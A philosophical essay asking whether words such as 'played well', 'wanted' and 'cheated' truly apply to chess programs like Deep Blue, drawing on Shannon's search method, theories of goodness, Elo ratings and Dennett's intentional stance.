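# Can a chess program play well or act badly? Evaluative and moral language applied to things without minds

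## What is in dispute when we say that a chess program plays well

People describe a chess program's games with the words they use for human players, and since about 1950 philosophers and programmers have argued over how many of those words are true of a machine. Someone might report, for example, that "the program saw the threat, gave up a rook, wanted the open file, played well, and did not cheat." (An open file is a column with no pawns on it, along which a rook can move freely.) Anyone who knows chess can follow this report, but it is harder to say whether it is true, because its words apply under different conditions.

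"Played well", "good move" and "blunder" are performance words, which rate play by the standards of the game. "Saw" and "wanted" are psychological words, which ascribe a state of mind. "Cheat", "honest" and "to blame" are moral words, which praise or condemn conduct. "Gave up a rook" is harder to classify. Anyone can check on the board that the rook was lost, but "gave up" suggests that the player foresaw the loss and accepted it.

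A person can accept one of these groups of words and reject another, as commentators did in print after the matches between Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, and Garry Kasparov, the reigning world champion. Kasparov won the first match, in Philadelphia in February 1996, by 4–2. An improved Deep Blue won the second, in New York in May 1997, by 3½–2½. In *Into the Deep Blue Yonder*, the philosopher Tim van Gelder (1997) described "deflationists" who accepted the performance words, granting that the machine played the best chess in the world, but rejected the psychological ones, holding that it had no intelligence at all. Van Gelder himself accepted both, arguing that Deep Blue plays a strong game and does so by thinking about its moves.

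In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott (1997) agreed that Deep Blue is too narrow to be actually intelligent, but allowed that it might be "a little bit" intelligent. He wrote that denying that it really thinks about chess is like denying that an aeroplane really flies because it does not flap its wings. The novelist John C. Wright goes furthest, rejecting even the words "plays" and "wins" for Deep Blue in *Reflections in a Chessboard*. In his view, a human player uses it to look up moves that other people worked out.

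Whether moral words apply to the program is a separate question. Someone who agrees with van Gelder that the program thinks may still deny that it is responsible for what it does. The report's last phrase, "did not cheat", is also odd because it is true of anything that cannot cheat, including the chessboard. A reader will probably take it to imply that the program could have cheated but refrained.

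### How a chess program chooses a move

In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), Claude Shannon set out the method on paper, and *History of Chess Engines* (2026) traces nearly every major idea in modern programs back to him. The program lists the legal moves in the position, the opponent's legal replies to each, and then the answers to those replies. It cannot continue to the end of the game because there are too many possible continuations. Assuming about 30 legal moves in a position and 40 moves in a game, Shannon estimated about 10<sup>120</sup> of them, and a machine that examined one every microsecond would need more than 10<sup>90</sup> years to choose its first move.

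The program searches a few moves ahead and scores the positions it reaches. Shannon offered a rough formula for the score, in which a positive total favours White. For each kind of piece, the program subtracts Black's number from White's and multiplies the difference by a weight: 9 for queens, 5 for rooks, 3 for bishops and for knights, 1 for pawns, and 200 for the king. It subtracts half a point for each of White's doubled, backward or isolated pawns, which are weak, and adds half a point for each of Black's. It also adds a tenth of a point for each legal move White has and subtracts a tenth for each one Black has. The king's 200 outweighs all the other terms together, which is how the formula accounts for checkmate.

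Suppose White has three possible moves, Black has three replies to each, and the program has scored the nine resulting positions.

| White's move | Scores after Black's three replies | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| Offer the rook | +1, +3, +4 | +1 |
| Take a pawn | −7, +1, +2 | −7 |
| Retreat the rook | −6, 0, +1 | −6 |

Black will pick the reply that is worst for White, so each move is worth only the lowest score in its row. White then takes the highest of those three values, +1, and offers the rook. In general, White picks the move *i* that maximizes the minimum score over Black's replies *j*. The lowest scores in the three rows come from Shannon's illustration, but the chess attached to them was invented to fit this report. On Shannon's piece values, −7 could be a queen lost for two pawns, −6 a queen lost for a bishop, and +1 a rook given up for a bishop and three pawns.

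Scores of this kind make sense only when the captures have stopped. Midway through a queen exchange, one side is briefly a queen ahead, and a program that scored the position then would misjudge it badly. Each line in the table must therefore continue past Black's reply until the position is quiet.

A programmer can replace most of the report with statements that nobody disputes. "Saw the threat" becomes "the search reached the reply that wins the queen, and the −7 lowered the value of taking the pawn." A program that searched only its own next move would have scored the pawn capture at +1 and played it. "Gave up a rook" becomes "the move with the best backed-up score allowed Black to capture a rook." "Wanted the open file" becomes "a rook on an open file has more legal moves, the formula adds 0.1 for each, and five extra moves are worth half a pawn." This last translation is much harder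 to give for the many current programs that learn their scoring function from large numbers of positions, because the function has no term for open files that a person could point to.

Deep Blue did all this on a very large scale, with 480 special-purpose chips. Contemporaries disagreed about its speed and about what to count. Van Gelder gave almost a quarter of a billion moves a second, McDermott 200 million "move sequences", and Schaeffer (2001), in *A Gamut of Games*, 200 million positions, against two for a human player. About 200 million positions a second is the best-supported figure. Van Gelder pointed out that no machine is fast enough to examine every continuation, so the software also needed rules of thumb, drawn from expert play, about which ones deserved attention.

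Wright mistakenly compares Deep Blue to a deck of cards on which a master has written the best move for every position. Shannon had considered such a "dictionary" and rejected it because it would need roughly 10<sup>43</sup> entries. Deep Blue computed most of its moves in positions for which nobody had written down an answer. Wright could instead base his denial on the fact that people wrote the rules of the computation, and that version may be defensible.

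### Four readings of the same sentence

People who disagree about "the program wanted the open file" often interpret the sentence differently. Read literally, it means that the program had a desire in the sense that Kasparov has desires, and it is false if the program had none. Daniel Dennett, who treats ascribing beliefs and desires as a method of prediction, can accept something close to this, but John Searle, who holds that a computer merely manipulates symbols, cannot.

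On a metaphorical reading, a speaker who says that a chess program "wanted" something invites a comparison without claiming that the program has a desire. Wright's example is an "angry" sunset. Nobody who uses that phrase could replace it with a longer, exact sentence, and nobody would ask them to. On a shorthand reading, the speaker could, if pressed, say something about legal moves and tenths of a pawn, but uses "wanted" to save time.

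The remaining possibility is technical redefinition, in which a field gives an ordinary word a new, stated meaning. Shannon defined "mobility" in his formula as the number of legal moves. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, redefined "mistake" by distinguishing two kinds. A machine makes an "error of functioning" when a mechanical or electrical fault causes it to behave in a way its designers did not intend, and an "error of conclusion" when it works as designed but prints something false. By analogy, a program that carries out its calculation correctly but plays a losing move has made an error of conclusion, and one can say so without taking any view about its mind.

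There is a similar published debate about biology. In *1. The Problem*, a post introducing her book *Pieces of Mind* (2018), the philosopher Carrie Figdor asks how to interpret scientists who write that fruit flies make decisions or that neurons have preferences. According to the book's review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she considers four answers: such statements are nonsense, metaphor, technical usage or literal. She defends the literal reading, on which "decide" refers to the same capacity in a fly as in a person. The list above has shorthand in place of nonsense, which is more useful for match reports because shorthand is something a speaker can mean, while "nonsense" is a judgment on what the speaker said.

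The technical reading is the strongest rival to Figdor's view. In *4. The Technical View, and Summing Up* she objects that its defenders have no principled way to distinguish the human capacity from the supposedly thinner non-human one without assuming what they set out to prove. That objection is fair when a scientist uses "decide" without stating the new meaning, but it has little force against Shannon's "mobility", whose new meaning he states. Her positive case also doesn't carry over easily to chess reporting, since it concerns peer-reviewed science and she sets popular writing aside. Drayson (2020), in *Why I am not a literalist*, doubts that case even for science. She thinks Figdor relies on disputed interpretations of scientific models, and that even a correct account of the models would not show that the psychological words are undergoing radical change.

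Words do change, however, and a use that begins as metaphor can become plain description. Turing expected this of "think". He called the question whether machines can think "too meaningless to deserve discussion", but predicted that by the end of the century "one will be able to speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted". He gave two causes, a change in the use of words and a change in educated opinion. If the word's meaning has widened, "the program thinks" may now be true although nothing about machines has changed. If only opinion has changed, people have come to believe the old claim, and they may be wrong. Shannon, also writing in 1950, described the same two possibilities. Since people generally held that skilful chess requires thinking, a program that played it would force them either to admit mechanized thinking or to narrow the concept. Shannon's own usage was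 cautious. In a passage he wrote for the February 1950 issue of Scientific American, "thinking" is in quotation marks and "a fair game of chess" is not.

Turing predicted that by the end of the century people would be able to speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. For chess programs, that date was too early. In 1997 van Gelder wrote that Deep Blue thinks, but he had to argue for it, and McDermott found "a lot of people rushing to assure us" that the machine was not intelligent.

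### When a correction is pedantic

Those people may have been right, but their correction may still have served no purpose. A working test, though not an established doctrine, is that a correction is pedantic when it is true but the hearer would not have drawn a false conclusion without it. For example, two club players are going over a game, and one says that the program wanted the open file. A bystander objects that programs don't want anything. Even if he is right, neither player was about to conclude that the program would be disappointed without the file, and their beliefs about the game don't change.

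The same correction can be useful to a different hearer. Someone who reads in 1997 that Deep Blue is a brilliant thinker may well assume that it could explain its moves or learn another game. It could do neither. McDermott noted that it could not discuss the game it had just won, or even recognize a chess piece, and van Gelder noted that it could not play checkers. Telling this reader that Deep Blue is not intelligent in the usual sense corrects several false expectations. By this test, then, whether a correction is pedantic depends on the exchange in which it is made, and applying the test requires knowing what hearers actually infer. A false correction is still wrong, whether or not it is pedantic. If Deep Blue did play chess, Wright's denial that it played is an error, which is a more serious fault than pedantry.

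On a rival view, a literal falsehood deserves correction even when it misleads nobody. The neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker supply one basis for this view. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews attributes to them the position that psychological words make no sense when applied outside the human case. If that is right, anyone who cares about talking sense has reason to object, whatever the audience believes. Wright concedes that "plays chess" is "a convenient shorthand" but corrects it anyway, because he thinks people forget the metaphor and begin to argue in earnest about what offended the sunset. His worry is still about false conclusions, though ones that take longer to form, and the working test can cover it by counting what hearers will come to believe after years of such talk.

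The test cannot accommodate the pure form of the rival view, which holds that accuracy is owed for its own sake. But even that view applies only when somebody has asserted a falsehood. If the club player meant "wanted" as shorthand, he made a true claim about scores and legal moves. The rival view is strongest when a speaker means a psychological word literally, or has never settled what he means by it. It is weak as an objection to "played well", because a critic would first have to show that good play requires a mind.

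## What makes a move, a player or a program good or bad

Whether good play requires a mind depends partly on what "good" means in phrases such as "good move" and "good player". The British philosopher Peter Geach addressed the meaning of "good" in *Good and Evil* (1956) by distinguishing two kinds of adjective. He called adjectives like "red" predicative, because "This is a red book" splits into two independent statements, that this is a book and that it is red. Adjectives like "big" are attributive, because what counts as big depends on the noun. "This is a big flea" does not split into "this is a flea" and "this is big". If it did, a big flea would be a big animal, since every flea is an animal.

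Peter Geach claimed that "good" and "bad" are always attributive. Suppose one person can see that a distant object is red, and a colour-blind friend with sharper eyes can see that it is a car. Together they know that it is a red car. But they could never learn that it is a good car by combining one person's knowledge that it is good with the other's knowledge that it is a car.

In *Normativity* (2008), the American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson gives the example of Alfred, who is a good tennis player and also plays chess. It does not follow that he is a good chess player. Someone choosing a tennis team may truly say "he's good" and someone choosing a chess team may truly say "he's bad" without contradicting each other, because each leaves out a noun that the hearers can supply. "Deep Blue is good" also needs a noun to complete it.

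Geach argued that "good" can apply to very different things without being ambiguous, and he compared it to "square of" in arithmetic. No single number will turn every number into its square, since you multiply 2 by 2 but 3 by 3. But "square of" has one meaning, and anyone who has the number can work out its square. Likewise, anyone who knows what a chess move is for can work out what a good one is.

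Geach also rejected the view, common at Oxford when he wrote, that people use "good" mainly to recommend things. Someone who understands cricket but doesn't care about it can say what makes a good batting wicket, and calling a man a good burglar is rarely a recommendation. If Geach is right, "the program's move was good" describes the move and can be false, whether or not the speaker admires the program.

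### Where the standard comes from

Thomson calls a kind "goodness-fixing" when being a thing of that kind sets the standard for being a good one. A toaster is for toasting bread, so a good toaster toasts bread well, but being a pebble sets no standard for being a good pebble. *Natural, Artifactual, and Moral Goodness* (2017), a paper in The Journal of Ethics, agrees with her about toasters and pebbles but faults her explanation, which equates a good member of a kind with a model one. A stone the size of a golf ball is not a model pebble, yet there is nothing wrong with it. The paper derives the standard for an artefact from what its makers or users intend or expect it to do. For example, a broken watch is still a watch because it is still supposed to keep time.

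Thomson calls both "B ought to move his rook" and "A ought to be kind to his little brother" directives, in contrast to evaluatives such as "E is a good tennis player". Presumably, only the directive about the brother is a moral judgment. Suppose that B is trying to let his young daughter win. A friend who told him to move the rook might take back the advice on learning this, but would have no reason to take back the claim that moving the rook was the best move.

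In "Instrumental and Technical Goodness", a chapter of *The Varieties of Goodness* (1963), the Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright distinguished two forms of goodness that matter for chess programs. Instrumental goodness is serving some purpose well, as a sharp knife does for a person carving meat. Technical goodness is being good at an activity. In the professions, technical goodness depends on instrumental goodness, since being good at medicine ultimately means curing the sick well. Chess skill has no such further purpose, and von Wright uses the chess player as an example of "pure technical goodness".

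He also noticed a difference between being a good K and being good *as* a K. A knife with a heavy handle may be good as a hammer without being a hammer. He added that people normally use "chess player" to mean more than someone who knows how to play, for example someone who is keen on the game or has worked hard to improve. Deep Blue was not keen on anything, but someone who refuses to call it a chess player for that reason can still say it was good as one.

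### Errors, and better ways to lose

Shannon's method of assuming the best reply at every turn gives an exact standard if someone carries it through to the end of the game. Every position is then worth 1, ½ or 0 to the player to move, depending on whether it is won, drawn or lost with best play by both sides. No move can raise this value, because it is already the value of the best move. A move is an error if it lowers the value, by turning a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss.

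Nobody has worked out the value of the starting position. Programmers have computed exact values for positions with up to seven pieces, kings included, but players and programs usually have to estimate the value of other positions. The standard still makes sense where nobody can apply it, just as a sum has a correct answer before anyone has added it up.

A more serious limit is that it cannot rank moves in a lost position, where every legal move leads to another lost position and so none is an error. Players nevertheless say that one defence is better than another. Suppose Black has a rook against White's queen, an ending that is normally lost, and must choose between two defences that both lose against best play. White is a club player who would win nine times in ten against the first defence but only six times in ten against the second, and draw the other games. Black's expected score is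 0.1 × ½ = 0.05 with the first and 0.4 × ½ = 0.20 with the second. The second is better against this opponent, though both are worth 0 against a perfect one.

Against someone who has studied the second defence, the order might be reversed. The judgment depends on the opponent, but it is still true or false, not a matter of taste. Von Wright discusses a similar case, a knife that is better for one man because its small handle suits his small hands. The man himself can be wrong about whether it is better for him. The defence is also better whether or not the player foresaw the difficulty, so calling it better, unlike calling it cunning, implies nothing about the player's state of mind.

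### Measuring moves and players

Exact values are rarely available, so commentators often use a graded measure called centipawn loss, where a centipawn is a hundredth of a pawn. A strong program scores the position after the best move it can find and after the move actually played, and the loss is the difference between the two scores. In the earlier example from Shannon, taking the pawn (−7) instead of offering the rook (+1) loses eight pawns, or 800 centipawns. The lower a player's average loss over all their moves in a game, the more accurately they played.

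This figure doesn't always match the exact standard. A player who is a queen and a rook ahead may lose about 300 centipawns by giving away a bishop and still have a won game. In a level endgame, a slip that the program scores at 80 centipawns may turn a draw into a loss. The figure also depends on which program calculates it and how deeply that program searches, and it tends to be lower in quiet games, where both players have fewer chances to go wrong.

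Von Wright distinguishes between symptoms and criteria of goodness. A brilliant record at medical school is a symptom of a good doctor, but someone with such a record may still turn out to be a poor one. Low centipawn loss is likewise a symptom of good play. Success in competition is closer to a criterion. A player who usually beats another is the better of the two at chess, because the aim of the game is to beat the opponent.

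The Elo system, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, turns competitive results into numbers. If player *a* has rating R<sub>a</sub> and player *b* has rating R<sub>b</sub>, then *a*'s expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>(R<sub>b</sub> − R<sub>a</sub>)/400</sup>)

where a win counts 1 and a draw ½. Equal ratings give 10<sup>0</sup> = 1 and an expected score of ½. If *a* leads by 400 points, the exponent is −1, so E = 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91. Over 100 games *a* should score about 91 points, which need not mean 91 wins: 85 wins, 12 draws and 3 losses come to the same total. After each game, *a*'s rating changes by a constant times the difference between the actual and the expected score. With a constant of 20, the favourite gains about 2 points for winning and loses about 18 for losing.

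The formula uses only the difference between two players' ratings, so a rating means nothing apart from the pool of opponents in which the player earned it. Giving each player a single number also ranks everyone in one order of strength. Von Wright warned against assuming such an order, because X may usually beat Y, and Y usually beat Z, without X usually beating Z. Suppose X scores 60 per cent against Y, Y scores 60 per cent against Z, and Z scores 60 per cent against X. If each pair plays the same number of games, all three players score 50 per cent overall and end up with about the same rating, so the formula wrongly predicts an even score in every pairing.

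### A program set to beginner level

None of these measures refers to what a program is for, which matters when a program is set to beginner level. A programmer can weaken the program by adding random amounts to its scores or by cutting its search short, so that in Shannon's example it takes the pawn and loses its queen. That is a terrible move by every standard of chess, but if the user has asked for a beginner's opponent, the program is working as it should and has made no "error of functioning" in Turing's sense.

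The program is therefore a poor chess player but a good practice partner. Under Elo's formula, a pupil with the same rating as the program can expect to score half the points. Against a program rated 2,000 points higher, the pupil's expected score is 1/(1 + 10<sup>5</sup>), or about one point in 100,000 games. Most pupils would learn little from such games, so the stronger program is a far worse practice partner even though it plays far better.

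A program can also play well because of a fault. If a programming mistake makes the beginner setting search at full depth, the program plays superbly but is malfunctioning. The user who complains that it is "no good" and the spectator who admires its moves can both be right, because they are applying different standards. *Natural, Artifactual, and Moral Goodness* gives the simpler example of a stopped clock, which is defective as a clock but may make quite a good "will return at" sign.

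"A good chess program" is ambiguous until the speaker says what the program is supposed to do. Many arguments about whether a program "made a mistake" can be resolved by noticing that one person is talking about the move and the other about the software.

### Whether moral goodness is one more standard

If the noun sets the standard for "good", then "good person" might work the same way as "good toaster". The British philosopher Philippa Foot defended a view of this type in *Natural Goodness* (2001), arguing that moral judgments of human action and character have the same structure as judgments about the health of plants and animals. In her view, a human being who acts badly is defective given how human beings live, just as a rabbit that won't eat grass is defective in that respect given how rabbits live.

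*Natural, Artifactual, and Moral Goodness* keeps Foot's structure but denies that the moral standard comes from biology. It applies the same pattern to artefacts, animals and people: this is a K, Ks are supposed to be F, this one is (or is not) F, so it is a good (or deficient) K in that respect. In moral evaluation, the kind is "human moral agent" rather than "human being", and a moral agent is someone able to ask what ought to be done and whether it is justified. A good moral agent uses that ability well. An infant lacks it, and so is neither morally good nor bad.

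Von Wright noted that a thing that does not belong to a kind is neither a good nor a poor member of that kind. If a program is not a moral agent, it is neither honest nor dishonest, however well or badly it plays.

In *Good and Action*, a later chapter of the same book, von Wright explained moral goodness through the benefit and harm that acts do, rather than treating it as another form of goodness alongside the technical and the instrumental. He first tried defining a morally good act as one that benefits somebody and harms nobody. By that definition, a beginner-level chess program that cheers up a sick child and harms nobody would be doing something morally good, if what it does counts as an act. He withdrew the definition because it leaves out what the agent intended or foresaw.

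An obvious objection to listing moral standards alongside those of chess is that anyone can escape the standards of chess by not playing, but a person who never took up morality is still wrong to be cruel. Geach's explanation was that people can avoid choosing a chess move but cannot avoid choosing how to act. He added that although a chess move is a human act, a good chess move need not be a good human act. For example, a father may be playing well but behaving badly when he crushes his daughter in her first game.

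The objection does not refute the pattern in *Natural, Artifactual, and Moral Goodness*, because a rabbit is also judged as a rabbit without having chosen to be one. On that account, people fall under the moral standard because of their abilities, whether or not they agreed to it. Foot also pointed out, in *Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives* (1972), that other rules besides morality apply to people who don't care about them. Advice to catch a certain train lapses if the traveller turns out to be going elsewhere. But a club secretary who tells a member not to bring ladies into the smoking room won't withdraw the rule just because the member is resigning tomorrow and doesn't care. In chess, advice to save the queen lapses if the player wants to lose, but the tournament rule that a player must move a piece he has deliberately touched still applies.

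The remaining objection is that morality, unlike etiquette or club rules, is supposed to give everyone a reason to comply. In 1972 Foot found no proof of this, and wrote that someone who rejects morality can be "convicted of villainy but not of inconsistency". She later abandoned that position and treated acting well as part of practical rationality. The dispute is about what moral standards require of people, and neither side gives any reason to infer "the program did wrong" from "the program played badly".

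The standards for playing chess well concern the positions that moves lead to and the results of games. Someone can apply them to a printed list of moves without knowing whether a person or a program chose them, so "well" has its ordinary sense when people say that Deep Blue played well. But "well" only describes how something was done, and von Wright's account of being good at an activity assumes that one engages in it. If the novelist John C. Wright is correct that Deep Blue did not play chess at all, then it played neither well nor badly, even though the moves were good.

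## The argument that a chess program can be said to have beliefs and aims

Someone who plays chess normally knows where the pieces are and is trying to win. If a program can have neither information nor aims, that is a reason to deny that it plays at all. Daniel Dennett gave the best-known argument that it can have both. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), he asked how a person facing a chess computer could predict its next move, and described three methods, which he called stances.

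From the physical stance, one predicts what the machine will do from its physical state and the laws of nature. From the design stance, one predicts this from what its parts, including its program, are supposed to do, assuming that nothing breaks. From the intentional stance, one predicts that the machine will do whatever is most sensible given its goals and information.

### Predicting a recapture

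Suppose a chess program is playing Black, and White's queen has just taken Black's queen on a square where a Black pawn can recapture. Material was level before the exchange. Black has about 30 legal moves, and apart from the recapture, none of them gives checkmate or wins anything of similar value.

To predict a chess computer's reply from the physical stance, an observer would record the voltage in every circuit when White's move arrives, then calculate how the voltages change until a move appears on the screen. The observer wouldn't need to know that the machine plays chess. Dennett called this a "pointless and herculean labor", but one that would work in principle. In practice, people use the physical stance mainly for breakdowns, such as predicting that an unplugged machine won't reply.

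From the design stance, the observer works through the program's instructions. If the program uses Shannon's method, it lists the 30 moves and examines White's replies to each. After the pawn takes the queen, both queens are gone and the score is close to 0. After any other move White's queen escapes, and the score is about +9. Shannon's terms for weak pawns and legal moves are too small to close that gap. The program is playing Black, so it picks the move with the lowest score and recaptures. The observer could also predict odd behaviour, such as a different move here if a programmer had told the program never to capture with a pawn.

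The intentional stance gives the answer much faster. The program has the information that its pawn can take White's queen. It aims to win, and a player who stays a queen behind will almost certainly lose, so it will recapture. This reasoning takes a second or two, and it works even if the observer has never seen the program's code.

Dennett wrote that the best chess computers of 1971 were too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance, and that an opponent's best hope was to work out the machine's best move and expect it to play that. His claim is about what people can predict at the board. A player with a second copy of the program could run it to see the reply, which amounts to a design-stance prediction made by machine.

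The method also depends on the skill of the person using it. A club player can foresee a recapture but will miss a deep sacrifice. He can still predict confidently that a much stronger program will beat him, without knowing which moves it will use, because that prediction relies almost entirely on the program's aim.

### Whether it "really" has beliefs

Dennett thought the step from "information" and "goals" to "beliefs" and "desires" was small. A man who owns an encyclopaedia in a language he can't read has the information in it only in a weak sense. A chess program has information about the position in a stronger sense, because it uses that information to choose a move, and this is close to what people mean by a belief.

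Dennett defined an intentional system as anything whose behaviour people can explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. He wrote that doubts about whether the chess computer really has beliefs and desires are "misplaced", because it can meet this definition without having them. An observer who prefers to talk about "belief-analogues" or "Intentional whatnots" will do the same calculation and predict the same move.

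Dennett's definition doesn't settle whether the program had a desire, which is what people disagree about when they read "the program wanted the open file" literally. His position in 1971 is closest to technical redefinition, since he gives "desire" a stated sense in which the sentence can be true and testable. He called the computer's rationality "pinched and artificial", and kept the definition separate from questions about consciousness and moral responsibility.

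Dennett also held that explanations of this kind are incomplete. Someone who says that the program "saw" the recapture assumes the intelligence that a theory of chess-playing ought to explain. He compared this to taking out a loan, which the theorist repays by describing a mechanism that can play chess without an intelligent reader or commander inside it. In Shannon's program, that mechanism is the search and the scoring formula.

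### From a useful method to a real pattern

A critic can agree that ascribing beliefs to a program is useful and still call those beliefs fictions. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) responded by comparing beliefs to centres of gravity. A centre of gravity is a mathematical point that nobody could find by cutting an object open, but it helps people describe how real forces act. He called his position mild realism, which lies between Jerry Fodor's view that beliefs are structures in the brain, written in a "language of thought", and Paul Churchland's view that there are no beliefs.

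Dennett counts a pattern as real if it allows a description of the data that is shorter than a full list, whether or not anybody has thought of that description. Imagine a grid of 900 dots in black and white stripes, with nine dots the wrong colour. Listing the colour of every dot takes 900 bits. We could instead describe the stripes and list the exceptions. Ten bits are enough to pick out any one dot, because 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024, so the nine exceptions take 90 bits. If describing the stripes takes another 100, the total is 190 bits, so the stripes count as a real pattern.

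A similar calculation works for chess. With 30 legal moves, it takes log<sub>2</sub> 30, or about 4.9 bits, to record which one the program played. Dennett estimated that in chess the intentional stance usually eliminates only 90 per cent of the legal moves. That leaves three, so recording the move takes log<sub>2</sub> 3, or about 1.6 bits. Over 40 moves the record shrinks from about 196 bits to about 63, provided that the move played is always among the three. A full method for finding the three sensible moves would take far more space to write down than one game saves, but the same method can be used for any number of games.

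The program's code would predict its moves even better than a description in terms of beliefs and aims. If the program makes no random choices, its code and the opponent's moves together determine every reply. That doesn't count against the pattern by Dennett's test, because a description only has to be more efficient than the full list of moves, even if a better description exists.

On this view, "it was trying to win" describes a pattern that exists across a large collection of the program's games, whether or not anyone looks for it. This is closer to the literal reading than his 1971 position, but philosophers disagree about how close. Millhouse (2021) finds it unclear how far the account is committed to realism, and proposes a stricter test based on how hard it is to interpret a physical system as having the pattern. If the pattern is really present, a short program should be able to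 interpret the system that way. "It has the information that the rook is on d1" would probably pass, since a simple rule can read the board position from the program's memory. "It wants the open file" might not, especially if the program learned its scoring function from examples.

### Ascribing beliefs when you have the code

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, John McCarthy (1979), one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, distinguished between when it is legitimate to say that a machine believes something and when it is useful. In his view, it is legitimate if the statement gives the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful if it helps somebody understand, predict, repair or improve the machine.

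Dennett had recommended the intentional stance for cases where the other stances are impractical. McCarthy argued that ascribing beliefs to a program is worthwhile even with a complete listing of it. A listing doesn't show what state the program is in at a given moment, and simulating it may be a billion times too slow. No finite number of simulations can establish a general statement, such as "it will give up a pawn to expose the king". Ascribing beliefs also helps with repairs. If a program fails to recapture, a programmer might guess that it is mistaken about which square White's queen is on, and then look for the code that caused the mistake.

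McCarthy wanted definitions that people could check against the machine. For a machine whose structure is known, one can write a rule B(s, p), which is true when the machine in state s believes the sentence p. In a chess program, s might be the contents of its memory and p might be "White's queen is on d5". Many such rules would be silly, so he added a condition on the rules, β(W, M, B), which holds when B is a good notion of belief for machine M in world W. A good notion gives M the beliefs, true or false, that people would expect it to have in that world.

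He also suggested a test for deliberate action, which helps clarify the phrase "gave up a rook". An output is deliberate if the machine would have produced a different one with different intentions. In the earlier example from Shannon, the program offered the rook because +1 was the best value available. If it had been trying to lose, against an opponent still trying to win, it would have taken the pawn for −7, so by this test it offered the rook deliberately. If a stuck circuit had produced the move, the program would have played it whatever its aim, and the move would not have been deliberate.

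McCarthy was willing to say that even thermostats have beliefs, and some people see that as a reason to reject the whole approach. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* (1993), the philosopher Jonathan Bennett offered a way to exclude thermostats without excluding chess programs. He proposed that talk of beliefs and desires is justified only when it unites episodes that otherwise have little in common. Suppose an animal waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical. One kind of stimulus always produces one kind of movement, so there is no need to mention what the animal wants. There is reason to mention it if the animal gets food by many different movements in many different surroundings, and the cases have nothing in common except that it could get food by doing what it did.

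A chess program recaptures with pawns, knights and rooks all over the board, and sometimes declines to recapture because another move is better. All these moves improve its chances of winning. The program's scoring formula also captures what they have in common, but only for that one program. Deep Blue and a program that learned its scoring function may share almost no code, but "it is trying to win" describes both.

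### When the program plays badly

Suppose the program pushes a pawn on the edge of the board instead of taking White's queen. Dennett thought people first explain such a failure by supposing that the program lacks information or has a different aim. The operator may have entered White's move incorrectly, so that the program has the queen on another square, or the program may be on its beginner setting. If no such explanation fits, people lower their estimate of the program's rationality. If it keeps failing, they stop asking what would be sensible and examine its design, where they may find that its search stops too early. Predicting a failure caused by a broken chip requires the physical stance.

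The assumption of rationality is very demanding in chess. An ideally rational player would believe everything that follows from its other beliefs, so if it knew the rules, it would know whether every position was won, drawn or lost. No person or program knows this for every position. By this standard, even "it didn't see the reply" describes a failure of rationality, because the possibility of the reply followed from information the program already had.

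The philosopher Stephen Stich objected that this ideal doesn't fit ordinary talk. In *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, an essay from the early 1980s that he later reprinted, Stich (2011) argued that people ascribe beliefs to irrational thinkers all the time. When a boy at a lemonade stand gives a customer two cents too little change, the customer first supposes that the boy is not yet good at sums, rather than that he thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or is trying to cheat. An astronaut can likewise know that his craft is in an asteroid's gravitational field but forget to allow for it when he sets the controls. Each explanation involves a belief and a failure to reason properly from it, which would make no sense in a theory where believers are ideally rational.

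Dennett could reply that ordinary talk of beliefs also breaks down when people reason badly. Stich answered that this is false, since there is nothing incoherent about a man who miscalculates his bank balance. Dennett's more promising defence is to start from an ideally rational thinker and then specify how a particular thinker falls short, for example in memory or reasoning.

Dennett had doubts about that defence. He accepted that people tolerate some poor performance from animals and chess computers and still ascribe beliefs to them. But he compared allowing a set level of error in the theory to adding an "Official Tolerance Rule" to chess, making a game legal if it has no more than *k* illegal moves. Weak players may make three illegal moves a game without noticing, but they are still trying to follow the ordinary rules. He also accepted that people predict lapses, as when a player says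 that his opponent will forget about the knight once the queen moves, but he thought a rigorous theory would restate such predictions in terms of design. In a 1981 paper that Stich quotes, he conceded that everybody relies on learned generalizations about what people believe and want, but insisted that these rest on a framework that assumes rationality.

The softer defence works better for chess programs than for people. Dennett asked what could justify attributing one particular set of inferences to a thinker rather than another. Nobody can specify that set for a ten-year-old girl, but a simple chess program's code specifies it. A program that searches three moves ahead works out the consequences of a position only to that depth, so an opponent can set a trap that takes four. The opponent may still say that the program "wants" the bait and "doesn't see" the trap, but he knows its search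 depth from the design stance.

Kasparov mixed the stances in a similar way after his 1996 match against Deep Blue. He wrote that the program drifted without a plan when it had no material to win, no king to attack and no other programmed priority to pursue, so he tried not to give it any such target. His account appears in *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book on the dangers of AI, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

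Stich's own theory does not rely on an ideal of rationality. It holds that to say someone believes it is raining is to say that they are in a state similar to the one that would lead the speaker to assert it sincerely. The similarity depends partly on the inferences the person would draw, so beliefs are easy to ascribe to someone who makes familiar mistakes but harder to ascribe when the mistakes are strange. This theory is less favourable to chess programs. A beginner who overlooks a recapture makes a mistake that every player recognizes. A program that calculates three moves perfectly and misses an obvious threat on the fourth fails in an unfamiliar way, so "it didn't see the threat" describes the program less well than it describes the beginner.

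Stich also argued that beliefs are internal states that help to cause behaviour, so what is inside the machine matters. He noted Dennett's concession that it would be in doubt whether people had beliefs if Martians turned out to be controlling them remotely. Their behaviour would still be just as predictable. Similarly, if a chess machine merely relays the moves of a hidden grandmaster, an opponent can predict its play from the intentional stance, but the beliefs behind the moves are the grandmaster's. So predictive success can't be all that people mean by ascribing beliefs and aims, though it is good evidence of them.

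### Wanting to win without caring

In If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, Yudkowsky and Soares deliberately use "want" without implying feeling. They say Deep Blue acted like something that "wants to win", although it felt nothing. People can be sure it did not have "the slightest passion for chess" because they understood its code in detail. A rising human player who lost all enjoyment and ambition would play much worse, but Deep Blue's search never depended on either.

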